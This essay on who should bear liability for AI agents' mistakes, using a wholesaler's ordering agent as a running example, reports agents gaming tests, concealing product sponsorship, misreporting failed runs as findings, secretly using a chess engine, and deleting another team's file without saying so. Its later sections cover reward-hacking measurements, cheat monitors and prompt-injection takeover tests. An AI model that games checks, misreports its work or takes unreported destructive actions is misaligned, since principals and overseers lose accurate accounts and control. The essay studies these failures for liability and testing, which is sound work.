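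Competence is difficult to define for an AI agent. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurance prices help to settle how much care and skill the law expects of a surgeon or a broker. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have nothing comparable. Developers use benchmarks to improve and rank models, but a court or a principal cannot tell from a high score what counts as competent work in a particular job. A wholesale firm that measures a 2% error rate may therefore not know whether 2% is acceptable. An industry body or a regulator could decide that for thousands of firms at once.

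Cheong and colleagues think liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest that legislators divide duties among the companies involved, as American law does for investment advisers, broker-dealers and the custodians who hold clients' assets. They also want records showing which company shaped an agent's behaviour at each stage, and when a provider's rules overrode the user's goals. These records would help the wholesale firm prove that a new model caused its wrong orders.

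But if many parties shape an agent, the user is one of them, so this argument does not justify moving every check to the others. A provider's interests may also differ from its customers'. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and the models concealed the sponsorship. If a yoghurt brand paid for such recommendations, the provider could truthfully report that its ordering agent got every quantity right, even though the wholesale firm overpaid for yoghurt. Partly for this reason, Cheong and colleagues call for independent tests that providers cannot run selectively.

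### Claims that the agent is a defective product

Makers have more reason to test if they have to pay for the faults they miss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that existing law needs to be adjusted rather than replaced. American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A manufacturing defect is one where an item departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is one where the whole product line is unsafe and a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The distinction does not fit AI neatly, but Herbosch sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

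Suppose a developer trained its model on invoices that confused cases with single pots. Under Herbosch's approach, an injured person would have to prove that the data were inadequate, but not that the developer collected them carelessly. Proving inadequacy is still hard for someone who has never seen the data.

Herbosch leaves some responsibility with the deployer, which chooses to rely on an agent and controls how far. The deployer could avoid nearly all harm by checking every output by hand, but the agent would then be of little use. When only the deployer is harmed, Herbosch thinks leaving the loss with it encourages it to rely on the agent sensibly, as long as the developer has given it clear and accurate information about what the agent can do. This reasoning does not extend to a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, because the cyclist never chose to rely on the car.

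The European Union has made it easier for some victims to sue manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness and cannot exclude that liability by contract. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

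Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If a defect made a household's shopping agent ignore a nut allergy, anyone who fell ill as a result could claim. Someone could also claim if a defect made their agent delete the family photographs. The yoghurt supplier could not claim, because it is a business and has lost only money.

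English product liability law is narrower. A&O Shearman explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will generally apply only if the AI is part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software. In the United States, Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

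### Claims that the maker was careless

Because of that uncertainty, Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. He defends it as the main basis for claims over foundation models, the general-purpose models that most agents run on. Negligence can help when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals one, while product liability may not. He also worries that strict liability would make developers hold back useful capabilities, since they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

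Existing negligence law leaves a gap that Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human seller could be liable for fraud, but the software is not a legal person, and the developer generally has no duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss. The customer may therefore have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan suggests giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

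That would not help the yoghurt supplier, because reading 40 as 400 is a mistake, not fraud. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. A supplier might argue that everyone expects an ordering agent to copy a number correctly, but a court may hesitate to call that a safety expectation.

He also proposes that if a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence, such as an expert's opinion on the model's training. This would matter a lot to someone with a small claim, and it would make developers answer for obvious failures without making them pay for every error.

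Liability can also discourage the checking it is meant to encourage. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating and disclosing risks if the results could be used against them in court. *Agents Aren't Agents*, apparently an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, mentions that providers might discard logs or keep internal records separate. The UKJT thinks a company that has sent out updates to address risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care. A&O Shearman notes the danger that companies will stop sending updates, but expects the fear of liability for not updating to outweigh it. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts must be able to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

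### When the supplier is the customer's agent

*Agents Aren't Agents* uses the example of LitAI, a fictitious literary agency whose software pitches novels to publishers. The paper concludes that the software can't be the novelist's legal agent, because it can't be liable for anything, so the only plausible agent is the company itself. An American court has provisionally accepted a similar argument about a real supplier.

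Derek Mobley sued Workday after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times to companies that used its software to handle job applications, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The federal discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, so the ruling would not automatically extend to a company that supplies ordering software.

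The case is still some way from a trial. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action over age discrimination, which allowed other applicants to join. Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that a June 2026 ruling required Workday to face claims over applicants its software allegedly screened out at other companies. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes that it says could include millions. The hearing on breaking up the collective is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

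The Workday case shows why people want to hold suppliers liable. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If one of its features is biased, correcting it once could help applicants to hundreds of employers, while an applicant who sued each employer separately would have to prove much the same thing each time. Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that customers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective.

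Making the supplier liable does not necessarily free the customer from liability. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. If a court treated the system provider as the wholesale firm's agent, the American rule on carelessly selecting an agent could also apply to the firm's choice of provider. Courts would not have to extend that rule to software, because the provider is a company and therefore already a legal person.

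### How contracts hand the risk back

A supplier that might have to pay for its agent's mistakes will usually try to limit its liability by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists common methods, including caps on damages, compulsory arbitration and terms that stop customers from suing as a group. A supplier can also ask users to approve what an agent has done, and later blame the harm on the user's decision. Real-estate agents, lawyers and some other human agents have duties they cannot contract out of, but most fields where AI agents work have no such rules.

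OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. They also required users to evaluate the output for accuracy and suitability, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it or sharing it. Users therefore owed OpenAI a duty to check, while the terms limited what they could recover if OpenAI's own checks had failed.

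A similar cap would leave the wholesale firm with most of its losses. Suppose the firm pays $6,000 a year for its ordering agent, and its contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. If the firm has to pay its supplier $120,000 in compensation for 40 wrong orders, it can recover at most $6,000 from the provider. The provider then has little reason to spend much on fixing the agent for the firm's sake, though it may still worry about losing the customer.

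The provider may be no better protected. A&O Shearman describes the companies that build applications as a "squeezed middle" because they may have to accept liability to their customers without being able to recover the money from the developer of the underlying model. If the developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, these contracts leave the liability with the wrong companies.

The cap does not bind the yoghurt supplier, but if the supplier sued the provider directly, it would again face the rule against recovering purely financial loss. English law restricts some exclusions of liability, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence. For ordinary business losses, the result depends largely on bargaining power. A national supermarket might negotiate a higher cap, but a small wholesaler would probably have to accept the standard terms or choose another agent.

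### Certificates, audits and registers

A firm choosing an AI agent could rely on a trustworthy certificate, much as a freight broker relies on a carrier's safety rating. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who proposes that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI unless a dedicated agency has certified it as safe. Makers would then have a strong reason to seek a certificate, and principals would not each have to judge the technical evidence.

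Existing schemes examine different things, and none of them would tell the wholesale firm how often its agent will get an order wrong.

| Scheme | What it examines | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier developers, which train the most powerful models | The developer's handling of severe risks | Agents that other companies build on the model, and everyday mistakes |
| AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society | The customer's own data, settings and permissions |
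| New York City's audits of automated hiring tools | How selection rates or scores differ by sex, race and ethnicity | Age, disability, and whether the tool picks good employees |

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will require such developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state has opened a register for them under that law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A register makes it easier to find out who is responsible for a model, but being listed is not evidence that the model is competent. These laws could still help the wholesale firm indirectly, since a developer that records serious incidents properly may also notice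 smaller ones.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the firm needs, because it applies to finished agents as well as the models behind them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, publishes the standard and also arranges insurance for agents. An outside auditor reviews the provider's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail. If the insurance pays out when a certified agent fails, the company has a financial reason to keep the standard demanding. It also has a reason to certify many agents, because each one could bring in an insurance customer.

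New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, lets several employers rely on one independent audit of the same tool. But an employer that has used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own data too. A similar rule for ordering agents would let a hundred wholesalers share one audit while requiring each of them to contribute its past orders.

Such a rule also needs enforcement. Mills reports that the city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that the state comptroller criticised enforcement in December 2025. The law's audits also don't cover age, so they would not reveal the age discrimination alleged in *Mobley*. An employer with a valid certificate could still face 15,000 such claims.

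### What an insurer would check

An insurer that covers 1,000 wholesalers can learn things that none of them could learn alone. If one ordering agent leads to twice as many claims as another, the insurer can charge more for it or refuse to cover it. It can also offer a discount to firms that have a person approve large orders, and a small firm could judge fairly well from the size of the discount what that precaution is worth.

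Relying on insurers works better for rare, expensive accidents than for frequent small ones. A firm that expects 40 wrong orders a year can plan for their cost, and an insurer would charge at least that much plus its own expenses. Most policies also make the customer pay the first part of each loss. If the firm has to pay the first $10,000 of each claim, the policy won't cover ordinary wrong orders. An insurer may be much more interested in an agent that can delete the company's database.

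Insurers can also decide not to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses do not require anybody to test an agent. If an insurer adds one, the insured firm has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. That may make the firm think harder about using the agent, but it does not move the checking to someone with more expertise.

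General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they may not have covered the yoghurt supplier's financial loss even without an exclusion. The wholesale firm would probably need a policy written for mistakes by AI agents. For insurance to replace individual checks, such policies would have to be common, and insurers would need to have seen enough claims to tell good agents from bad ones. An insurer that cannot yet do this will ask the firm for its own test results, so the firm will still have to check the agent.

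### What the maker cannot know

The main objection to this view is that developers do not know the task, the data or the powers that a principal will give the agent. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A developer can train a model to avoid drastic steps, but it does not know which customers will let an agent reset a mail server. The person who grants that permission can limit the damage without understanding how the model works.

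Under English law, a maker's liability already depends partly on how much it could have known. The UKJT is reluctant to hold developers of general-purpose models liable for unforeseeable uses, partly because such models have so many uses. The maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, is more exposed to liability. It may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to notice them and that they would cause harm. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent specifically for ordering food should expect to bear more responsibility for wrong quantities than the developer of the underlying model, at least where the law allows a claim for the loss.

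In a conclusion quoted by Pinsent Masons, the UKJT also says makers are unlikely to be liable when somebody deliberately misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the maker could and should have prevented the misuse. The UKJT compares a developer to a knife manufacturer that knows some of its knives will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman finds the comparison weaker than the UKJT suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread harm.

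The objection limits the cheapest-avoider argument but does not defeat it. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers use the same ordering agent, and each would spend $5,000 on a month's trial. Each firm would spend $4,000 of that looking for faults that affect all of them, and $1,000 looking for faults that come from its own product names and settings. Together, the trials would cost $5 million. If the provider looked for the common faults once, for $500,000, and each firm checked only for its own, the total would fall to $1.5 million.

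The firms could save another $1 million by doing no checking, but they would then miss the faults specific to each firm. If those faults affect only one order in 200, each firm sends ten more wrong orders a year, which cost its suppliers $30,000, so spending $1,000 to find the faults would be well worthwhile. A household that buys eggs has fewer specific needs to test and much less money at stake, so it could reasonably leave nearly all the checking to the provider.

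For the wholesale firm, a certificate could replace much of the trial, just as a local authority's licence for doormen was enough for the nightclub owner in *Naylor*. But a doorman's licence covers roughly the job he will do at the club, while the provider may have had its agent certified with a setting that makes it ask before spending money. Somebody at the firm would still have to read the certificate before turning that setting off.

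## Can a principal find out whether an AI agent is competent?

A duty to check is fair only if a careful principal can learn something from checking. Suppose the wholesale firm tested its ordering agent for a month and still had no idea how often it would order 400 cases of yoghurt instead of 40. A court that held the firm liable for skipping such a test would be punishing it for omitting a formality. Strict liability would then make more sense, because nobody would have to argue about the test. Developers, certifiers and insurers would have the same problem, since a certificate based on such tests would be no more informative.

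A principal can learn a fair amount about an agent's competence, mostly by trying the agent on the principal's own work, but the results may soon be out of date.

### Hiring a buyer and choosing an agent

An employer hiring a human buyer can ask for references, look up licences and convictions, and talk to the applicant. These checks can fail. In *Ponticas*, for example, the applicant's two references were his mother and sister. But an employer can also assume that someone who does the hard parts of a job well will manage the easy parts, which a firm can't assume about an AI agent.

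| Evidence on a human buyer | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and licences | Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method | The tasks may not resemble the job |
| The applicant's CV | The supplier's own report | The supplier decides what to publish |
| References | Independent tests | Testers choose different tasks and reach different rankings |
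| Criminal or driving record | Public reports of failures | Nobody knows how many uses went well |
| Trial period | The principal's own trial | A short trial misses rare faults |

The record is probably the weakest of these. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, sorted by a language model. About 17% of the reports involve destructive actions, and the model rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. Unlike a driving record, which covers one driver, the posts cover many agents in many versions, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. The collection could still give the wholesale firm ideas about what to test.

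Interviewing the agent doesn't help much either. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tests, and all five took banned shortcuts. When the testers later asked about the cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Human applicants also describe themselves flatteringly, but interviewers have a lifetime of practice at noticing it.

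A principal can test an AI agent thousands of times before it starts work, whereas no human applicant would sit through a year's worth of practice orders. An agent that took 90 seconds per order, as Unilever's agents do, could work through the wholesale firm's 2,000 orders from last year in 50 hours, without any real deliveries. Two copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and settings are also much more alike than two employees with the same diploma, so one firm's test results can be useful to another.

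### High scores on somebody else's tasks

The easiest evidence to find is a benchmark score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, describe several problems with them. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them.

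In October 2026 Epoch therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standards it applies to staff. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the text limit too low for 22% of the runs to produce an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

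Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models are nearly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A firm that used the index to choose between them would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

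One reason is that a single index number averages very different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index scores of GPT-6 Astra (166) and Fable 5.1 (164). Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A firm that wanted an agent to write code would have done better with Fable, despite its lower index score.

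Results can differ even more within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between August and mid-October, the company's agents completed 79% of research tasks without human help when the work involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when it involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The same researcher might give an agent both kinds of task.

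OpenAI also compared success rates by how long a task would take a person. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes the company's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. People who learn what an agent does well will give it more of that work, which raises its success rate even if the agent stays the same. If the wholesale firm's clerk kept the awkward orders, the firm could wrongly take the agent's low error rate as proof that the agent could handle every order.

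Independent testers also disagree about which model is best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks that they prepared with 14 specialist data companies, in fields such as chip design, law, finance and software. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. On tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 by a wide margin. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ, but neither set included ordering groceries such as yoghurt.

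The standard of success matters as much as the choice of tasks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and web design. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, about six times as many as the best agent when the test began, but most clients would still have been disappointed. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as fixing billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The best agent, which used Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the problems. That figure comes from only ten tasks, although the results cover 640 runs across eight combinations of models and software.

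These low figures shouldn't discourage the wholesale firm too much. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones, and stock orders are fairly clearly defined. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So a principal that tests an agent on the work it needs done can get a clear yes as well as a clear no, though it can hardly get either from a general ranking.

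### When the test is at fault

A benchmark can also mismeasure performance on the task it covers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that a well-known customer-service benchmark counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. An ordering test could have the same flaw. If the right answer on one day in three is to order nothing, an agent that never orders anything scores 33%.

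Such flaws seem to be common. In its latest benchmark reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and could not find enough information to decide on four others (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A food wholesaler has little chance of telling whether a benchmark is sound if specialists couldn't tell for half of the ones they reviewed.

An agent can also pass a test that looks sound by using information it would not have in the real setting. The US standards institute NIST calls this "solution contamination". The wholesale firm could cause it by accident if it tested the agent on last March's orders but left April's stock records where the agent could read them. The agent might then seem to predict demand perfectly because it could see what happened.

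The more general problem is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. An ordering agent that the firm judges only by how often the shelves run empty could score very well by ordering far too much of everything. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents do this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gave ordinary tasks to agents built on 20 models and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

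*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times by Gray Swan. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
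| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences are very large, and a buyer could not have guessed them from the models' general reputations. Smaller differences are less informative. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, which is the range of rates that fit its results reasonably well, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer can't be sure that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one of the 25 and never in the others. The second agent might be safe for a firm that keeps it away from that kind of task.

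The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in one test but scored well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capability test. Google's newest models were among the most resistant when Gray Swan tested whether outsiders could use hidden instructions to take over an agent.

Testers have trouble counting how often agents cheat. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to read through everything an agent did, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds a known loophole into each task and a program detects when an agent uses it. In Epoch's November results, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a reason for a firm with little money for testing to be careful about having a second AI model mark the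 agent's work.

### What suppliers publish

A firm will naturally begin with what the provider has published. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a typical announcement, OpenAI writes that the model can handle tedious tasks such as filling out online forms and updating customer records. OpenAI also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Both statements can be true, but the score suggests a less reliable model than the description does, and neither gives an error rate for a particular job.

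Comparing suppliers is even harder. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* points out that neither developer tested its new model against the other's, because the other's did not exist yet when it ran its tests. The independent tester Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 ahead on its two main indices, while OpenAI's own charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere else.

Suppliers publish even less about finished agents than about the models inside them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that the suppliers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results. It found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some suppliers may have published more since. But a firm that asks a supplier for an agent's error rate on food orders may still find that there isn't one, and a duty to check could not reasonably require the firm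 to obtain it. The duty could require the firm to ask, and to treat the lack of an answer as a reason to test the agent or give it fewer powers.

Price is a poor substitute for such a document. In *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Toloka, a data and testing company, ran agents five times each on tasks that involved following company policies. Fable 5 did best and cost $4.24 a task, while Opus 4.7 cost $7.22 and GPT-5.5 cost $5.39. Toloka has an interest in persuading firms to buy tests, but the point about price doesn't depend on that.

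Outside testers also have commercial interests. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It publishes its data by model and by environment, so customers can look up the kind of task they care about.

### How many test orders are enough

Suppose the wholesale firm runs 100 test orders and the agent gets every one right. The agent may still make mistakes. An agent that gets one order in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, and one that gets two in 100 wrong has a 13% chance.

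Statisticians turn this around and ask which error rates would make a clean result surprising. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets one order right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* orders right in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If an agent passes 100 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by *n*, where *n* is the number of tests. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate enough once *n* is above about 30.

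| Test orders with no failure | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong orders a year at that rate | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 200 | $600,000 |
| 100 | about 3% | 60 | $180,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 20 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 6 | $18,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 2 | $6,000 |

After 100 tests without a failure, the firm still can't rule out 60 wrong orders among the 2,000 it handles each year. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is the number of orders it handles in a year and a half.

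The upper bound is roughly a worst case that the tests have not ruled out. The true rate may be far lower, so the firm should not treat the bound as the rate to expect. To get an expected rate, the firm has to combine the test result with what it believed beforehand. If it had thought every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, it would expect a rate of about 1% after 100 clean tests, or 20 wrong orders a year. That starting point is very pessimistic for a product that hundreds of other firms already use, so a realistic estimate would probably be lower. A court should also keep the two figures apart. A supplier's lawyer could truthfully say that the firm's tests did not rule out 60 wrong orders, but that does not mean the firm expected 60.

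The bound rises to about 4.7% if the agent fails one of 100 tests, and to about 6.2% if it fails two.

It takes many more tests to compare two good agents than to rule out a terrible one. Suppose one agent gets 2% of orders wrong and another gets 3%, a difference that costs the supplier $60,000 a year. In a month's trial of about 170 orders each, the firm would expect three or four mistakes from the first agent and five from the second, but the worse agent could easily make fewer mistakes by luck. The firm would have to give each agent about 3,800 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. So a small firm can't prove with a month's trial that it chose the better of two good agents, and it would be unreasonable to require it to.

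A short trial is better at revealing what kinds of mistakes an agent makes than how often it makes them. If the agent confuses cases with single pots even once, someone at the firm can find the cause in that order and limit quantities, without knowing whether the mistake would happen in 1% or 3% of orders.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the test orders are a fair sample of the real ones. If the firm tests the agent on orders from a quiet February, it learns little about how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas. A random sample can also miss errors on rare kinds of order. Suppose 5% of the firm's orders use an unusual unit, such as half-pallets, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong. It would then get 20 orders wrong a year. A random sample of 100 orders would contain about five with half-pallets, and the agent would have roughly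 a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. The firm could learn much more about these errors by testing 100 half-pallet orders instead, although the result would apply only to half-pallets.

The tests also have to be independent. If the firm runs the same 100 orders 30 times, it gets 3,000 results but has tested the agent on only 100 different orders. An agent that reads all 100 correctly may still misread the first order from a new supplier.

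Somebody also has to know the right answers. The obvious source is the firm's past orders, but those include the buyers' mistakes. If the buyers got 3% of orders wrong, 3,000 past orders would contain about 90 errors, and an agent that got every order right would appear to fail about 90 times. A person would have to check the disagreements one by one, which is quite manageable for stock orders because records of returned goods show many of the mistakes. It's much harder for a negotiation or a reply to an angry customer, where two competent people might not agree on the right answer. Being able to test an agent thousands of times is therefore most useful for work whose results a program can mark.

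Testing several agents can also make the result misleading. Suppose the firm tries ten agents, each with a true error rate of 3%, and buys the first one that passes 100 tests without a mistake. Each agent has about a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 39% chance that at least one will. The winner's perfect score is partly luck, so the firm should test it again on new orders. The same applies to a provider that tests many versions of its agent and publishes the best result.

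### The same order, put another way

A principal also wants to know whether an agent that got an order right today will get it right tomorrow. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can handle the same request differently each time. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

If an agent handles nine in ten orders correctly, it matters a great deal to the firm whether the failures are all on one type of order or could happen on any order. The first case is easy to manage because a clerk can take over that type. The second is much harder, since someone would have to check every order. The average score is the same in both cases, and only repeated runs of the same orders can tell them apart.

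In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Their measures cover how consistent the agent is from run to run, how well it copes with changes in its surroundings, and how predictable and severe its failures are. They tested 14 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Developers have released several generations of models since, but a buyer still can't assume that an agent with a higher score will be more reliable.

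Small changes in a test's wording can affect the results more than chance does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that tested GPT-6 Astra's "ability" by having it play chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine available on the same computer in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang thought the instruction was unclear, since someone might reasonably count the available tools as part of the model's ability. When he added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of five further attempts.

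Five attempts are so few that, by the exact formula, they are compatible with a rate of up to 45%, although the change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck. The experiment bears on the wholesale firm in two ways. First, an agent that appears to misbehave may be following a loose instruction in a way that its principal didn't foresee, and the principal can sometimes fix that by writing one more sentence. Second, a test result depends on the instruction as well as the agent. If the firm tests its agent with carefully written orders and the clerk then types "same as last week but more yoghurt", the firm has tested a different task from the one the clerk gave the agent.

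### How a good result goes out of date

A firm's test results for an agent may no longer hold after the provider replaces the model inside it. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. A month later, their successors were 17 points apart, because Anthropic's score had risen and OpenAI's had not changed. Epoch may not have used exactly the same tasks in both rounds, so differences in the tasks could explain some of that gap.

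Cheating rates can change just as quickly. Gray Swan measured 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Even after an improvement like this, a firm that built its precautions around the older model's behavior would have to check whether they suit the newer one. An update that makes a model better on average can also make it worse at one firm's job, and the supplier bears the cost if nobody notices. The firm can at least rerun its old test orders after each update, which will usually take less work than the first trial because the firm already has the answers.

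A principal can make its test of an agent out of date by changing how it uses the agent. Suppose a firm tests an agent that drafts orders for a clerk, then lets the agent send the orders itself. The error rate may be the same, but nobody catches the errors. If the firm gives the agent access to email, the agent can make mistakes that were impossible during the test. Some agents also change without anyone deciding that they should. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a study of agents that add to their own memory and tools as they work, and calls the harmful form of this "mis-evolution". New employees also learn on the job, but a manager generally has some idea of what they have been learning.

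A trial of one agent will also miss the influence of other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when a label said it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This should not worry a firm with a single ordering agent, but if that agent shares a record of its work with other agents that handle pricing or deliveries, the firm would have to test them together.

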